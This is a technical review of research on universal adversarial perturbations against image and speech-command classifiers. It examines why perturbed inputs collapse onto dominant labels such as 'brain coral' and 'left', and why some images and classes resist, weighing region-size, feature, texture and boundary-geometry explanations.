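A single pattern optimised on real photographs fools far more images than class-specific patterns computed from a network's weights. On VGG-16, the single pattern reached a fooling rate of 97.4%, while the 1,000 class-specific patterns of Gupta and colleagues averaged 46.00%. Nearly all the fooled images got the same wrong label, and about 1,300 of the 50,000 validation images kept their original one. Researchers have tried to explain the common wrong label by the size of its region, and the unchanged labels by the texture of the photographs.

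### Dominant labels and the large-region hypothesis

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their perturbation pushed images towards a few labels when they graphed its effect on the network GoogLeNet. Each label was a point, and an arrow ran from label i to label j if the perturbation caused most images of class i to be classified as j. The graph split into separate pieces, and in each piece most arrows pointed to a single label. The algorithm had no target label, so nobody had chosen these dominant labels in advance. The researchers hypothesised that these labels "occupy large regions in the image space", which would make them good destinations for most images.

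The effect also appears in newer attacks and networks. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) attacked nine ImageNet networks and measured the share of perturbed images that received the most common label. The share was 35% in AlexNet, 51% in ResNet-50, and 93% in VGG-16 and VGG-19. It was between 64% and 79% in the three vision transformers, which use a different architecture from the other six networks. Without an attack, each label gets about 0.1% of the images.

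The large-region hypothesis is about the class that perturbed images end up in, whereas the volume claim is about the class they start in. A class could attract images from all the others and still lose few of its own, because a perturbation that pushes all images towards one region should mostly push that region's own members deeper into it. If the dominant class did have an unusually large region, it would probably also have a low fooling rate, which would count against the volume claim.

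### The "brain coral" test

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), tested the hypothesis on VGG-16. Their shared perturbation, which changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 255, sent 90.1% of validation images to the label "brain coral". To derive a prediction from the hypothesis, they also assumed that region size is the only cause of dominance and that the share of images a label receives is proportional to the size of its region. Brain coral's region would then be far larger than the other 999 combined, and random noise should also send most images there. Under random noise, 42.7% of the images changed label, but only 50 images, or 0.1%, ended up as brain coral. Regions of equal size would give the same share, and the validation set contains 50 photographs of brain coral.

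The result rules out the hypothesis in this strict form. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of proportionality is their own, and the original hypothesis doesn't need it. An algorithm that searches for the best direction could send nearly all images to a region that is only slightly larger than the others.

Random noise also can't generally measure the volume of a region. It samples the immediate surroundings of each photograph, so the 0.1% shows that brain coral doesn't fill those surroundings. It would miss a region a little further off in one particular direction. VGG-16 takes images with 150,528 pixel values, so a pattern that changes every value by 10 moves an image a distance of about 3,880. Noise that changes each value by a random amount of up to 25 moves the image even further in total, but typically only about 14 in any direction chosen beforehand. Suppose that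 brain coral filled the entire half-space beyond a flat boundary 2,000 away from each photograph. A universal perturbation that pointed straight at this boundary would carry every image across, but the noise would almost never do so. Sutton and colleagues similarly concluded from their model of high-dimensional data that the number of random samples needed to find even one perturbation that changes a label grows exponentially with the dimension.

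The strength of the noise also matters, but Zhang and colleagues didn't state it. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, random perturbations about as large as a universal one changed only around 10% of labels, so a rate of 42.7% suggests much stronger noise.

A different experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They optimised the perturbation on photographs from a single class and tested it on all classes. A perturbation made from photographs of quilts fooled VGG-16 on 91.8% of the validation images, compared with 97.4% for one made from all classes. The dominant label, however, depended on the training class. The paper's supplementary material (2021) lists eight training classes, each with a different dominant label. Carbonara gave brain coral, quilt gave candle, accordion gave peacock, and tow truck gave dome.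 Repeated runs with the same training class mostly gave the same label.

The network and its decision regions were the same throughout, so region size can't be the only thing that determines the dominant label. Similarity to the training images may play a part. Training on images of the miniature pinscher made Irish wolfhound the dominant label, and training on the Sussex spaniel made it timber wolf. But training on images of shields made it German short-haired pointer, which doesn't resemble a shield.

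Some labels may still be easier to push images towards than others, whatever the training images. Brain coral was the dominant label in three of the nine networks that Ye and colleagues attacked. They also made targeted perturbations for VGG-16, which push images towards a label the attacker chooses. These moved 93.7% of images to brain coral when it was the target, and between 73% and 84% to each of ten other targets. A large region could explain this advantage, as could visual features that are easy to imitate with a faint pattern. Vadillo and colleagues tested the large-region hypothesis on spoken commands by sampling the input space in a different way.

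### Perturbations as features, images as noise

Zhang and colleagues' own explanation starts from the network's output for the perturbation alone. It uses a method they had developed a year earlier, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. The network processes the image, the perturbation and their sum separately, producing 1,000 logits for each. If the sum's logits correlate more strongly with the perturbation's than with the image's, the perturbation dominates the network's response.

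To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together and gave the sums to the network VGG-19. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, that photograph was the one with the stronger correlation.

The supplementary material to *Understanding Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the method to individual photographs:

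| Photograph and network | What was added | Correlation with the photograph's logits | Correlation with the added pattern's logits | Label of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorikeet, VGG-19 | random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Lorikeet, VGG-19 | a perturbation made for this photograph | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
| Lorikeet, VGG-19 | a universal perturbation | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
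| Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | a universal perturbation | −0.04 | 0.76 | chow |
| Pineapple, VGG-19 | a universal perturbation | 0.96 | −0.11 | pineapple |

The image-specific perturbation changed the predicted label from lorikeet to macaw but barely changed the overall pattern of logits. The universal perturbation replaced that pattern with its own. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images act on them like noise. The pineapple photograph is an exception because its features outweighed those of the perturbation. They also outweighed the features of a jeep photograph when Zhang and colleagues added the pineapple to it.

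In the brain coral study, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole validation set. The classes with the highest logits for the perturbation alone were almost the same, and in almost the same order, as those with the highest average logits for the perturbed images. For 100 random images, they compared the network's activations layer by layer using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The activations for the perturbed image were more similar to those for the original image in the first few layers, but more similar to those for the perturbation in most later layers. In all nine networks in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the dominant label was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone.

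Part of this evidence follows from the design of the attack. Zhang and colleagues optimised their perturbation to make the logits of each perturbed image as different as possible from those of the original, so low similarity to the image is expected. The high similarity to the perturbation is more informative, because they did not optimise for it. When they did so directly, the fooling rate fell from 97.4% to 94.6% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152. An older attack called GD-UAP, which increases activations in every layer, showed similar but somewhat weaker dominance.

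In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found features of the target class in targeted perturbations made for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When magnified, the patterns contained shapes that resembled birds, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars. The researchers also tested random patches of the patterns separately, and the patches that looked most like the target class fooled the network most often. The universal patterns kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas image-specific perturbations fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues didn't study untargeted perturbations, but they expected similar properties because these usually push most images to one label.

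Even an unoptimised pattern can work this way. Zhang and colleagues added a checkerboard of 2×2-pixel squares to ImageNet photographs, using a perturbation limit about 2.5 times as large as in their other experiments. VGG-19's accuracy fell to 3.1%. Most networks labelled the checkerboard by itself "window screen", a class whose photographs contain such grids.

This account still involves geometry. If the perturbation dominates the logits, adding it moves photographs from all over the input space into one decision region. On VGG-16, that region contains 90.1% of the perturbed photographs but only 0.1% of those with random noise. Brain coral therefore dominates because its region lies one fixed step away from most photographs, not necessarily because the region is large. The similarity of the logits doesn't explain why the network has such a region.

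Ye and colleagues propose an answer based on neural collapse, in which the activations in a network's last layer before the logits tend to shrink towards a single point for each class late in training. If the images of a class have nearly the same activations at that layer, a perturbation that fools the network on one of them should fool it on the others. Consistent with this, making the perturbation from one image per class instead of 50 lowered the fooling rate by less than 1 percentage point on each of six networks. Their reasoning conflicts with the spread claim, since it implies that the tightest classes are the easiest to fool with a single perturbation. But they measured the collapse over the whole dataset, so they didn't test whether tighter classes have higher fooling rates.

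### The images that survive

The survivors are the images that keep their original label, right or wrong. To find out whether survival is a matter of luck, Zhang and colleagues made five perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs and compared the survivors. One perturbation left 1,282 images unchanged and another left 1,307. If survival were independent from one perturbation to the next, the two groups would share about 34 images (1,282 × 1,307 / 50,000). They shared 1,028. Zhang and colleagues then attacked five different networks, each with a perturbation made for it:

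| Networks | Survivors of each attack | Survivors in common | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 1,309 and 1,816 | 962 | 48 |
| VGG-16 and AlexNet | 1,309 and 1,748 | 658 | 46 |
| VGG-16 and GoogLeNet | 1,309 and 4,745 | 1,046 | 124 |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 4,745 and 4,890 | 2,749 | 464 |

About 80% of the images that survived the attack on VGG-16 also survived the attack on GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture and different weights. The direction of one particular perturbation does not easily explain this overlap. The resistance must come from the images themselves, or at least from how image classifiers in general respond to them.

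A large margin is an obvious possible explanation for survival. A photograph far from every boundary in all five networks would survive all five attacks, whatever its texture or the shape of its class region. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the margins of survivors with those of other images. In the earlier paper's examples, the lorikeet, the space shuttle and the pineapple all received their correct labels with 100.00% confidence before the attack, but only the pineapple survived. However, confidence is a poor measure of distance from a boundary, because very different logits can all round to 100%.

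These counts don't show how the surviving images are distributed across classes. The 1,282 survivors could come from 26 classes that escaped entirely, or from nearly every class, with one or two images each. The dominant class can account for at most about 50 survivors, or 4%, because only about 50 images have any given label before the attack.

The number of surviving images limits how many classes can be resistant. A class-wise fooling rate below 20% means that at least 41 of a class's 50 images survive. Even the weakest of the five perturbations for VGG-16 left 1,438 survivors, enough for at most 35 such classes. Gupta and colleagues found 77 resistant classes using class-specific patterns computed from VGG-16's weights. If the two copies of the network are comparable, at least 42 of those 77 classes resisted only a weak attack. Their low fooling rates would then reflect how poorly the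 weight-based patterns suited them, rather than the size or shape of their regions.

### Texture and the class ranking

Zhang and colleagues found that the images that survived the shared attack tended to have more edges, more contrast and more repetitive patterns than the others. They called this a preliminary check, and the published comparison shows three survivors and three fooled images. The same group had already examined texture class by class in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), using frequency as the measure of texture.

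A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad waves that describe smooth areas, such as the side of a white washbasin. High frequencies are narrow waves that describe sharp edges and fine detail, such as the pattern of a peacock's feathers. Natural images have most of their energy at low and medium frequencies. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the energy is spread by calculating the entropy of the Fourier image z,

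E(z) = −Σ P(z(i, j)) log P(z(i, j)),

where the sum runs over all frequencies (i, j), and P is the probability assigned to each element. They took higher entropy to mean more high-frequency content. This is reasonable for most photographs, but entropy measures how evenly the energy is spread, not how high the frequencies are. If P is an element's share of the total, a perfectly regular pattern of fine stripes has low entropy, because its energy sits at a few isolated frequencies.

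Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG-19 with a universal perturbation that targeted the label "red panda". The overall success rate was 78.67%, but the attack succeeded on only about 40% of images in the most robust classes and on 100% in the least robust. Chance can't produce this gap, because if every class had a true rate of 78.67% and 50 test images, even the lowest measured rate among 1,000 classes would be around 60%. The most robust classes had repetitive patterns and the least robust had smooth surfaces, judging from one random photograph for each of eight classes at either end.

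The evidence from all 1,000 classes is difficult to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ranked the classes by attack success and by entropy, and the cosine between the two rankings, treated as vectors, was 0.68. They also ranked the classes by how accurately one neural network could recover their images after another had hidden them inside other photographs. This third ranking had a cosine of 0.74 with the attack success ranking and 0.77 with the entropy ranking. They described the relationships as strong and attributed them to frequency.

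Whether that is right depends on a detail that they didn't state. If they subtracted the average rank from every rank before the calculation, the cosine is the ordinary rank correlation ρ. A value of 0.68 would then mean that texture and attack success share 46% of their variance. If they used the ranks from 1 to 1,000 as they stand, all the numbers are positive, and two completely unrelated rankings have an average cosine of

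3(1,000 + 1) / (2(2 × 1,000 + 1)) ≈ 0.75.

In that case the cosine is about 0.75 + 0.25ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation. A cosine of 0.68 would correspond to a rank correlation of −0.28, or 8% shared variance. Attack success would then fall as entropy rises, which fits the texture account, but the relationship would be weak. The cosines of 0.74 and 0.77 would correspond to almost no relationship.

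Another difficulty is that the perturbation is targeted, so an attack counts as successful only if the network calls the image a red panda. An image that becomes a sea lion instead counts as a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiments with eight other target classes, perturbations for VGG-19 sent an average of 71.6% of images to the target but changed the labels of 91.6%, so about 70% of the images that missed the target still changed label. A class with a 40% success rate under the red panda attack may therefore have a high fooling rate, and the ranking may partly reflect how similar each class is to a red panda. Showing that textured classes are resistant in general would require an untargeted perturbation or many different targets.

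The evidence on individual images is stronger. Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation to high-entropy (textured) and low-entropy (smooth) images and compared VGG-19's activations with and without it. At the sixth convolutional layer, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed activations was about 0.9 for high-entropy images and about 0 for low-entropy ones. The perturbation therefore changed the network's response to smooth images far more than its response to textured ones.

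They also made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one photograph and the high frequencies of another. People see mainly the low-frequency photograph. VGG-19 gave 20.39% of the hybrids the label of the high-frequency photograph and only 0.52% the label of the low-frequency one. The comparison favours the high frequencies, since the filter assigned fewer than 1% of all frequencies to the low-frequency part. But the result fits the idea that the network gets much of its evidence from fine detail. A universal perturbation made of fine detail would then easily outweigh the evidence for a washbasin, but less easily the evidence for a peacock.

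### Does texture compete with geometry?

Texture is a property of the photograph alone, but it can affect margins and boundaries, which also depend on the classifier. If a photograph contains a lot of fine detail that supports its correct label, a high-frequency pattern may have to be larger before another class's score overtakes the score of the correct class. The boundary is then further away in the direction of the perturbation.

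Research on adversarial training supports such a connection. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes work in which adversarial training greatly increased the margins against high-frequency perturbations but left the models more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. The distance to the decision boundary thus depends on the perturbation's frequency, and training can change that distance.

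On this reading, texture is an alternative to volume, spread or an intricate boundary as an explanation of resistant classes, but it is compatible with margin. A textured class could survive because of its fine detail even if its region were no smaller and its boundary no simpler than those of other classes. A study could separate texture from margin by comparing images with the same shortest distance to the boundary. If the textured images still survived more often, texture would have to act through the direction in which the boundary is close, rather than through closeness in general.

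Another test would be to remove the fine detail from photographs and see whether this makes networks easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in their checkerboard experiments. With the checkerboard added, eight networks averaged 25.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 20.8% on photographs whose high frequencies had first been removed. With random noise instead of the checkerboard, the same filtering lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 48.1%. Filtering evidently makes photographs harder to recognise under any disturbance, so the further loss under the checkerboard isn't evidence that texture had protected them. The results also aren't broken down by class.

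Texture doesn't protect classes in every setting. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found the opposite in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where the most vulnerable class relied on high-frequency content and the least vulnerable on low-frequency content. This may be because adversarial training changes which frequencies a network relies on. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cites work in which deep classifiers were more sensitive to low-frequency than to high-frequency perturbations. Zhang and colleagues argue that such findings mainly concern image-specific perturbations, and that only universal ones need high frequencies to fool a network on most images.

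That argument doesn't cover the smooth muscle in Wang and colleagues' microscope images, which partly resisted a shared perturbation. Smooth muscle has an even texture, which Zhang and colleagues associate with the most vulnerable ImageNet classes.

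## Speech commands: a class that fills the sampled space and is hard to fool

The ImageNet counts of surviving images are not broken down by class, but for spoken commands, Vadillo and colleagues published the fooling rate of every class under 30 universal perturbations. They also sampled the input space at random to compare the sizes of the decision regions. The network labeled every sample "silence", a class that was hard to fool with all 30 perturbations. Other classes were even harder to fool with some perturbations but easy to fool with others.

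### Twelve classes and ten perturbations

*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a collection of one-second recordings for training small devices to recognise single words. Ten of the twelve classes are the words "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". The other two classes are "unknown", which covers the dataset's 25 other words, such as the digits, "bird" and "happy", and "silence", which consists of clips from longer recordings of background noise.

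Each recording is a list of 16,000 values between −1 and 1. Software cuts it into 99 short, overlapping frames and summarises each frame with 40 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe how the sound's energy is distributed over low and high frequencies. A small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer classifies these coefficients, and it classified 85.52% of the test recordings correctly. With about 400 test recordings per class, the standard error of a class-wise fooling rate is at most about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 on ImageNet.

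Vadillo and colleagues adapted Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm to sound and ran it on 1,200 training recordings, 100 per class. Their version keeps a step only if it raises the fooling rate on the whole training set. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 0.1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a recording, changes each value by 0.0008. Warden discarded recordings whose average absolute value was below 0.004 because they were probably too quiet to understand. The perturbation is therefore at most about a fifth as loud as the faintest recordings in the dataset.

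Ten runs of the algorithm produced ten perturbations, with an average fooling rate of 37.94% and a maximum of 46.34%. They are much weaker than the best universal perturbations for images.

### Dominant classes keep nearly all their own inputs

Vadillo and colleagues call a class an attractor for another class if the perturbation sends at least a third of that other class's inputs to it. A class is dominant if it receives at least a third of all inputs from the other classes or is an attractor for at least a third of those classes. For comparison, a perturbation that spread inputs evenly over the eleven wrong classes would send about 9% to each.

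In practice, they judged dominance by the share of *fooled* inputs that a class received, which is a looser standard. In one run, "unknown" received 50% of the fooled inputs and "left" received 45%, but neither received even a fifth of the inputs that the network had originally classified correctly. By the looser standard, "left", "unknown" or both were dominant in nine of the ten runs. The class-wise fooling rates depended heavily on which class was dominant:

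| Dominant class | Runs | All classes | "left" | "unknown" | "up" | "yes" | "silence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 5 | 38–46% | 0% | 37–52% | 40–56% | 55–59% | 12–18% |
| "left" and "unknown" | 2 | 35–38% | 2–4% | 15–26% | 27–50% | 42–48% | 11–15% |
| "unknown" | 2 | 30–34% | 1–13% | 1–2% | 30–36% | 26–30% | 11% |
| "up" | 1 | 33% | 29% | 50% | 0% | 18% | 17% |

When one class dominates alone, almost none of its own inputs change label. In each of the five runs that "left" dominated, at most one of its roughly 370 correctly classified recordings changed label. This is expected, because a push towards "left" moves recordings of that word deeper into their own region.

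The "unknown" class lost only 1–2% of its correctly classified inputs in the runs it dominated, even though its accuracy before the attack, 66.42%, was the lowest of all classes. High accuracy therefore can't explain this immunity.

"Up" had a fooling rate of 0% in the run it dominated and 27–56% in the other nine. The network never changed, so the class's decision region was the same in all ten runs. A class can therefore be completely resistant to one perturbation and vulnerable to another of the same size.

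How often a non-dominant class is fooled also depends on which class is dominant. Perturbations fooled the classifier on 55–59% of "yes" inputs when "left" was dominant, 26–30% when "unknown" was, and only 18% when "up" was. "Yes" was one of the easiest classes to fool in the first case and one of the hardest in the last. No single number for the size, spread or boundary shape of "yes" can predict all these rates, because the direction of the perturbation changes between runs.

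### Barring the dominant classes

Next, Vadillo and colleagues made ten new perturbations with "left" barred as a destination class. The algorithm ignored the boundary with "left" when it chose a step, and rejected any step that moved the current recording into that class. "Unknown" became dominant in nine runs and "up" in one. When they barred both "left" and "unknown", "up" was dominant in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one.

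"Go" is normally among the easiest classes to fool. Its fooling rate was 50–64% in the ten original runs but 0% in the run it dominated. The rate for "right" was also 0% in both runs it dominated, compared with 24–31% in the other eight runs with the same two classes barred.

Barring "left" as a destination made it less resistant but still partly protected, because the perturbations continued to send some inputs there. In one run, "left" received 20% of the fooled inputs and 4% of its own inputs were misclassified, while in another it received 1% and 28% of its own were misclassified. The degree of immunity thus seems to depend on how strongly a perturbation pushes inputs towards a class.

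These runs also show that an average over several perturbations can be misleading. In the ten original runs, "left" had an average fooling rate of 5%, the lowest of all twelve classes. With both "left" and "unknown" barred as destinations, the average for "left" was 25%. Most of its apparent resistance came from the attack's tendency to move inputs into "left", and more perturbations from the same algorithm wouldn't have revealed this.

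"Unknown" provides only weak evidence on the spread claim, because Vadillo and colleagues didn't measure spread. The class contains 25 different words, so its examples are probably more scattered than those of a single-word class. When it wasn't dominant, however, its fooling rate was 35–52%, about average for the words.

The average fooling rate fell from 37.94% to 34.90% when "left" was barred and to 33.75% when both classes were. Vadillo and colleagues added significance tests in the 2022 journal version of their paper and found that both drops were significant, but the difference between them was not. They took this to suggest that some classes are "more dominant than others". The drops also complicate their suggestion that preventing dominant classes could produce stronger attacks. An attack without a dominant class would have more inputs to fool, since a dominant class is nearly immune,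 but their algorithm replaced the barred destinations with less effective ones.

### Perturbations aimed at each class in turn

The network classified each perturbation, played by itself, as the dominant class with high confidence. Image networks do the same with universal perturbations. During the first pass through the training recordings, this confidence rose with the fooling rate (average correlation 0.79). Vadillo and colleagues therefore tried optimising the confidence alone. For each of the twelve classes, they made 100 perturbations that the network would assign to that class as confidently as possible, within the usual size limit. They used no recordings, so the method had no information about the inputs whose classification the perturbations would have to change.

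The perturbations also worked on recordings, but less well. Depending on the target, 83–96% of the fooled inputs were classified as the target class. The average fooling rate was highest for the targets "left" (32.57%) and "unknown" (30.31%), both of which were significantly more effective than the other ten, according to the journal version. "Up" came third with 25.53%, which is consistent with it becoming dominant once the first two were barred. However, the ranking only partly predicted which classes would replace them, because "stop" and "no" ranked above "right" and "go" but never became dominant.

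Vadillo and colleagues hypothesised from these results that a class is dominant if the network is especially sensitive to the patterns it associates with that class. They didn't identify the patterns or explain why the network is more sensitive to some of them, so the hypothesis only partly explains dominance.

The experiment is a cleaner test of immunity than the original runs because each of the twelve classes serves as the target. The target class's average fooling rate was 0% in every case.

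It also gives a fooling rate for every pair of source and target classes. Perturbations aimed at "no" fooled the network on 72% of recordings of "go", and those aimed at "go" fooled it on 69% of recordings of "no". Perturbations aimed at "yes" fooled it on only 25% of "go" and 35% of "no". "Go" and "no" rhyme, so their regions are probably close together. "Up" and "off" each had a fooling rate of 56% when the other was the target. These pairs fit the idea that an input close to another class's region is easy to fool, whatever the size of its own region.

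### A million random sounds, all labelled "silence"

Vadillo and colleagues tested the hypothesis that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. They generated one million inputs by drawing each of the 16,000 values uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and the network classified all of them as "silence". At 95% confidence, the other eleven classes together fill less than three millionths of the sampled space.

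Yet "silence" received 0% of the fooled inputs, rounded to the nearest percentage point, in each of the 30 runs. Perturbations deliberately aimed at "silence" also did poorly, with an average fooling rate of 17.85%, lower than for any other target except "yes". Under this measure of volume, a huge region doesn't make a class dominant, and "left" and "unknown" can dominate with tiny regions.

"Silence" had a fooling rate of 11–18% in the ten original runs, while the other classes averaged 44.97%, excluding each run's dominant classes. This also counts against the volume claim, which implies that "silence" should have had the highest rate because its region is the largest. The half-space model, however, predicts a low rate for a very large region. The rate for "silence" stayed between 8% and 17% when "left" or both "left" and "unknown" were barred as destinations, so its resistance, unlike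 that of "left", doesn't come from being a destination.

But this is only one class, and the test can't rank the other eleven because the measured volume of each was zero. Their average fooling rates in the original runs still varied widely, from 5% for "left" to almost 60% for "no".

The random samples are also nothing like the recordings. They are loud hiss, with an average absolute value of 0.5, which is 125 times Warden's cutoff for discarding quiet recordings. As vectors, their lengths are all close to 73, about 730 times the perturbation limit. The random variations average out over so many dimensions that the million samples sound nearly the same. A network could label this hiss "silence" and still divide the space around real speech quite differently.

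The training data may explain why the network labels hiss "silence". *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) lists the dataset's background noise as six one-minute files, one of them "white noise", a steady hiss with equal energy at all frequencies. The random samples have the same flat spectrum. If training clips for "silence" came from all six files, the network learned to call this kind of sound "silence". The test result may therefore reflect how Warden defined the class more than the volume of regions in general. Sampling at the loudness or with the spectrum of speech would be more informative.

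"Silence" was also the class the network recognised best, with 99.51% accuracy before the attack. Part of this figure may be an artefact. *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* (2024) warns that the same slice of noise can end up in both the training and the test set. Even within the test set, some of the 408 clips must overlap, because the six files contain only about 360 seconds of sound.

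High accuracy suggests large margins, which would protect a class whatever the size of its region. Among the nine words other than "left", the average fooling rate in the original runs falls as accuracy rises, with a correlation of about −0.74 (leaving out "up" in the run it dominated). Extending this trend to the 99.51% accuracy of "silence" gives a fooling rate of about 32%, more than twice the observed average of 14%. However, accuracy is a crude measure of margin near 100%, because a class can move further from the boundary without gaining much accuracy.

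Loudness may explain the rest. The dataset's companion training code, TensorFlow's *input data* (2017), makes each "silence" example by multiplying a clip of noise by a random factor between 0 and 1. Vadillo and colleagues don't state whether they prepared their clips this way. If they did, many clips would be loud enough to drown out the perturbation. In the quietest clips, the network would receive little but the perturbation, which it labels as the dominant class when it receives the perturbation alone. The fooling rate for "silence" would then mostly reflect the share of very quiet clips and would hardly depend on which class the perturbation targeted. The rate was unusually steady, at 10–15% for all eleven targets other than "silence" itself, whereas the rate for "no" ranged from 23% to 69%. Sorting the clips by loudness would show whether this explanation is right.

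### Directions that many recordings share

"Left" might be dominant because of the position of its boundary rather than the size of its region. Vadillo and colleagues tested this by looking for directions in which many recordings lie close to a boundary.

They first computed a separate perturbation for each recording that moves it to the closest boundary along a nearly shortest path. Because the network classifies MFCCs rather than raw sound, they then calculated how each perturbation changed its recording's MFCCs. They scaled each change, a vector of 99 × 40 = 3,960 numbers, to length 1.

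The next step was a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a collection of vectors. The first singular vector is the direction that captures the most of the collection, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each vector's singular value measures how much it captures. The singular values would fall slowly if the perturbations all pointed in unrelated directions, whereas the first few would be much larger than the rest if many perturbations pointed the same way.

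For the raw sounds, the singular values fell slowly, much as they did for random noise. For the MFCCs they fell fast, with most of the information in about the first 150 directions. Raw values may hide a shared pattern because the same sound has very different values at each moment if it starts a millisecond later, but a similar balance of frequencies. The conversion to MFCCs evidently produces much of the concentration, since the changes that random noise caused in the MFCCs were concentrated in even fewer directions. The concentration by itself is therefore no evidence about decision boundaries.

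Vadillo and colleagues tested whether the shared directions also cross boundaries by adding random mixtures of the first 100 singular vectors to the coefficients of test recordings. The mixtures had length 100, about the median size of the change that the ten universal perturbations caused. They fooled the network on about 48% of the recordings, compared with 17% for mixtures of singular vectors from random noise. Mixtures of the first 500 vectors did hardly better than those from noise, at 18%, so the useful directions come early in the list. In the journal version, the first 50 vectors, added one at a time, had an average fooling rate of 56.3%, compared with 18.7% for those from random noise.

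Finally, they recorded which wrong labels each vector produced:

| Share of all errors that went to "left" or "unknown" | First 50 vectors from adversarial perturbations | First 50 vectors from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| more than 50% | 84% of vectors | 32% of vectors |
| more than 70% | not reported | 2% of vectors |
| more than 80% | 62% of vectors | not reported |

The directions that take many recordings across their nearest boundary thus lead mainly to the two classes that dominate under universal perturbations. An algorithm that adds up small steps towards the nearest boundaries would tend to drift in these directions, even without a target class. In this explanation, dominance depends on where a class's region lies relative to the recordings, rather than on how much of the space it fills. "Left" can have a boundary close to many recordings even if it takes up almost none of the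 sampled space. "Silence" fills that space but lies in few of the directions that take many recordings across their nearest boundary.

Adding a singular vector changes the coefficients of every recording by the same amount, whereas the effect of playing a sound over a recording depends on what the recording already contains. This may be why single vectors fooled the network more often than universal perturbations of a similar size. Perhaps no audible sound produces exactly these changes.

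The analysis explains why "left" and "unknown" are immune, since pushing inputs towards a class keeps that class's own members in it. It explains less about "silence", which resists even though the perturbations don't push inputs towards it. Breaking down the singular vectors' fooling rates by source class would show whether "silence" is far from its boundary in all the shared directions or only in those that lead to "left" and "unknown".

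## Curved boundaries and directions shared by many inputs

In the speech experiments, a small set of directions moved many recordings across their nearest boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in 2017 that such shared directions are enough for a universal perturbation to exist. One of their theorems covers boundaries that are flat around each input, and the other covers boundaries that bend towards it. A class might resist for different reasons under the two theorems.

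### Flat boundaries that face the same way

Let r(x) again be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of x. It points along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For simplicity, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that every input has a margin of 1, so all lengths in the theorems are multiples of the margin.

The flat theorem requires almost all normals to lie close to a subspace S of m dimensions, where m is much smaller than the number of pixel values. In symbols, ‖P r(x)‖ ≥ 1 − τ, where P projects a vector onto S and τ is a tolerance. The boundary must also be flat enough that any v with |r(x)·v| ≥ 1 changes the label of x when we either add v or subtract it. This has to hold for every v of length up to

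ρ = √(2.72m) / (δ(1 − τ)),

where 2.72 is Euler's number and δ is the share of inputs that may escape. Some v of length at most ρ then changes the label of x + v or x − v for at least a share 1 − δ of all inputs.

The proof uses a random vector v of length ρ in S. In m dimensions, the component of a random vector along any fixed direction is typically 1/√m of its length. A vector whose length is a large enough multiple of √m therefore probably has a component of at least 1 along r(x). For the ρ above, this probability is at least 1 − δ for each input. On average, a random v therefore works on at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs, so at least one v must work on that share or more.

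With m = 10, δ = 0.2 and τ = 0, the formula gives a length of about 26 margins. This limit is loose, since a random vector in ten dimensions reaches the same share at about 12 margins. If the normals pointed in unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random vector would need a length of about 220 margins.

A linear classifier with L classes always meets the condition on normals, because its normals span at most L − 1 dimensions. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that this makes the guaranteed length too large to explain why real universal perturbations are so small.

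The choice between x + v and x − v matters for individual classes. The fooling rates of v and −v add up to at least 1 − δ, so the theorem guarantees only that the better of the two has a fooling rate of at least (1 − δ)/2, or 40% when δ = 0.2. Inputs that only −v fools keep their predicted label when v is added, and they may make up entire classes, as in the example of two classes on either side of a straight line. The theorem also doesn't restrict which inputs neither v nor −v fools. With 1,000 equally frequent classes and δ = 0.2, they could be all the members of 200 classes.

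### Crossing a boundary sideways

A perturbation can also reach a boundary without moving towards its nearest point. Suppose an input lies at distance r from the boundary and we push it sideways, at a right angle to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, the distance stays at r however far we push. If the boundary bends towards the input with curvature k, the distance after a sideways step t is about

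r − kt²/2,

which reaches zero at t = √(2r/k). (Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend.)

| Distance r | Curvature k | Sideways step that crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (flat) | none |
| 1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
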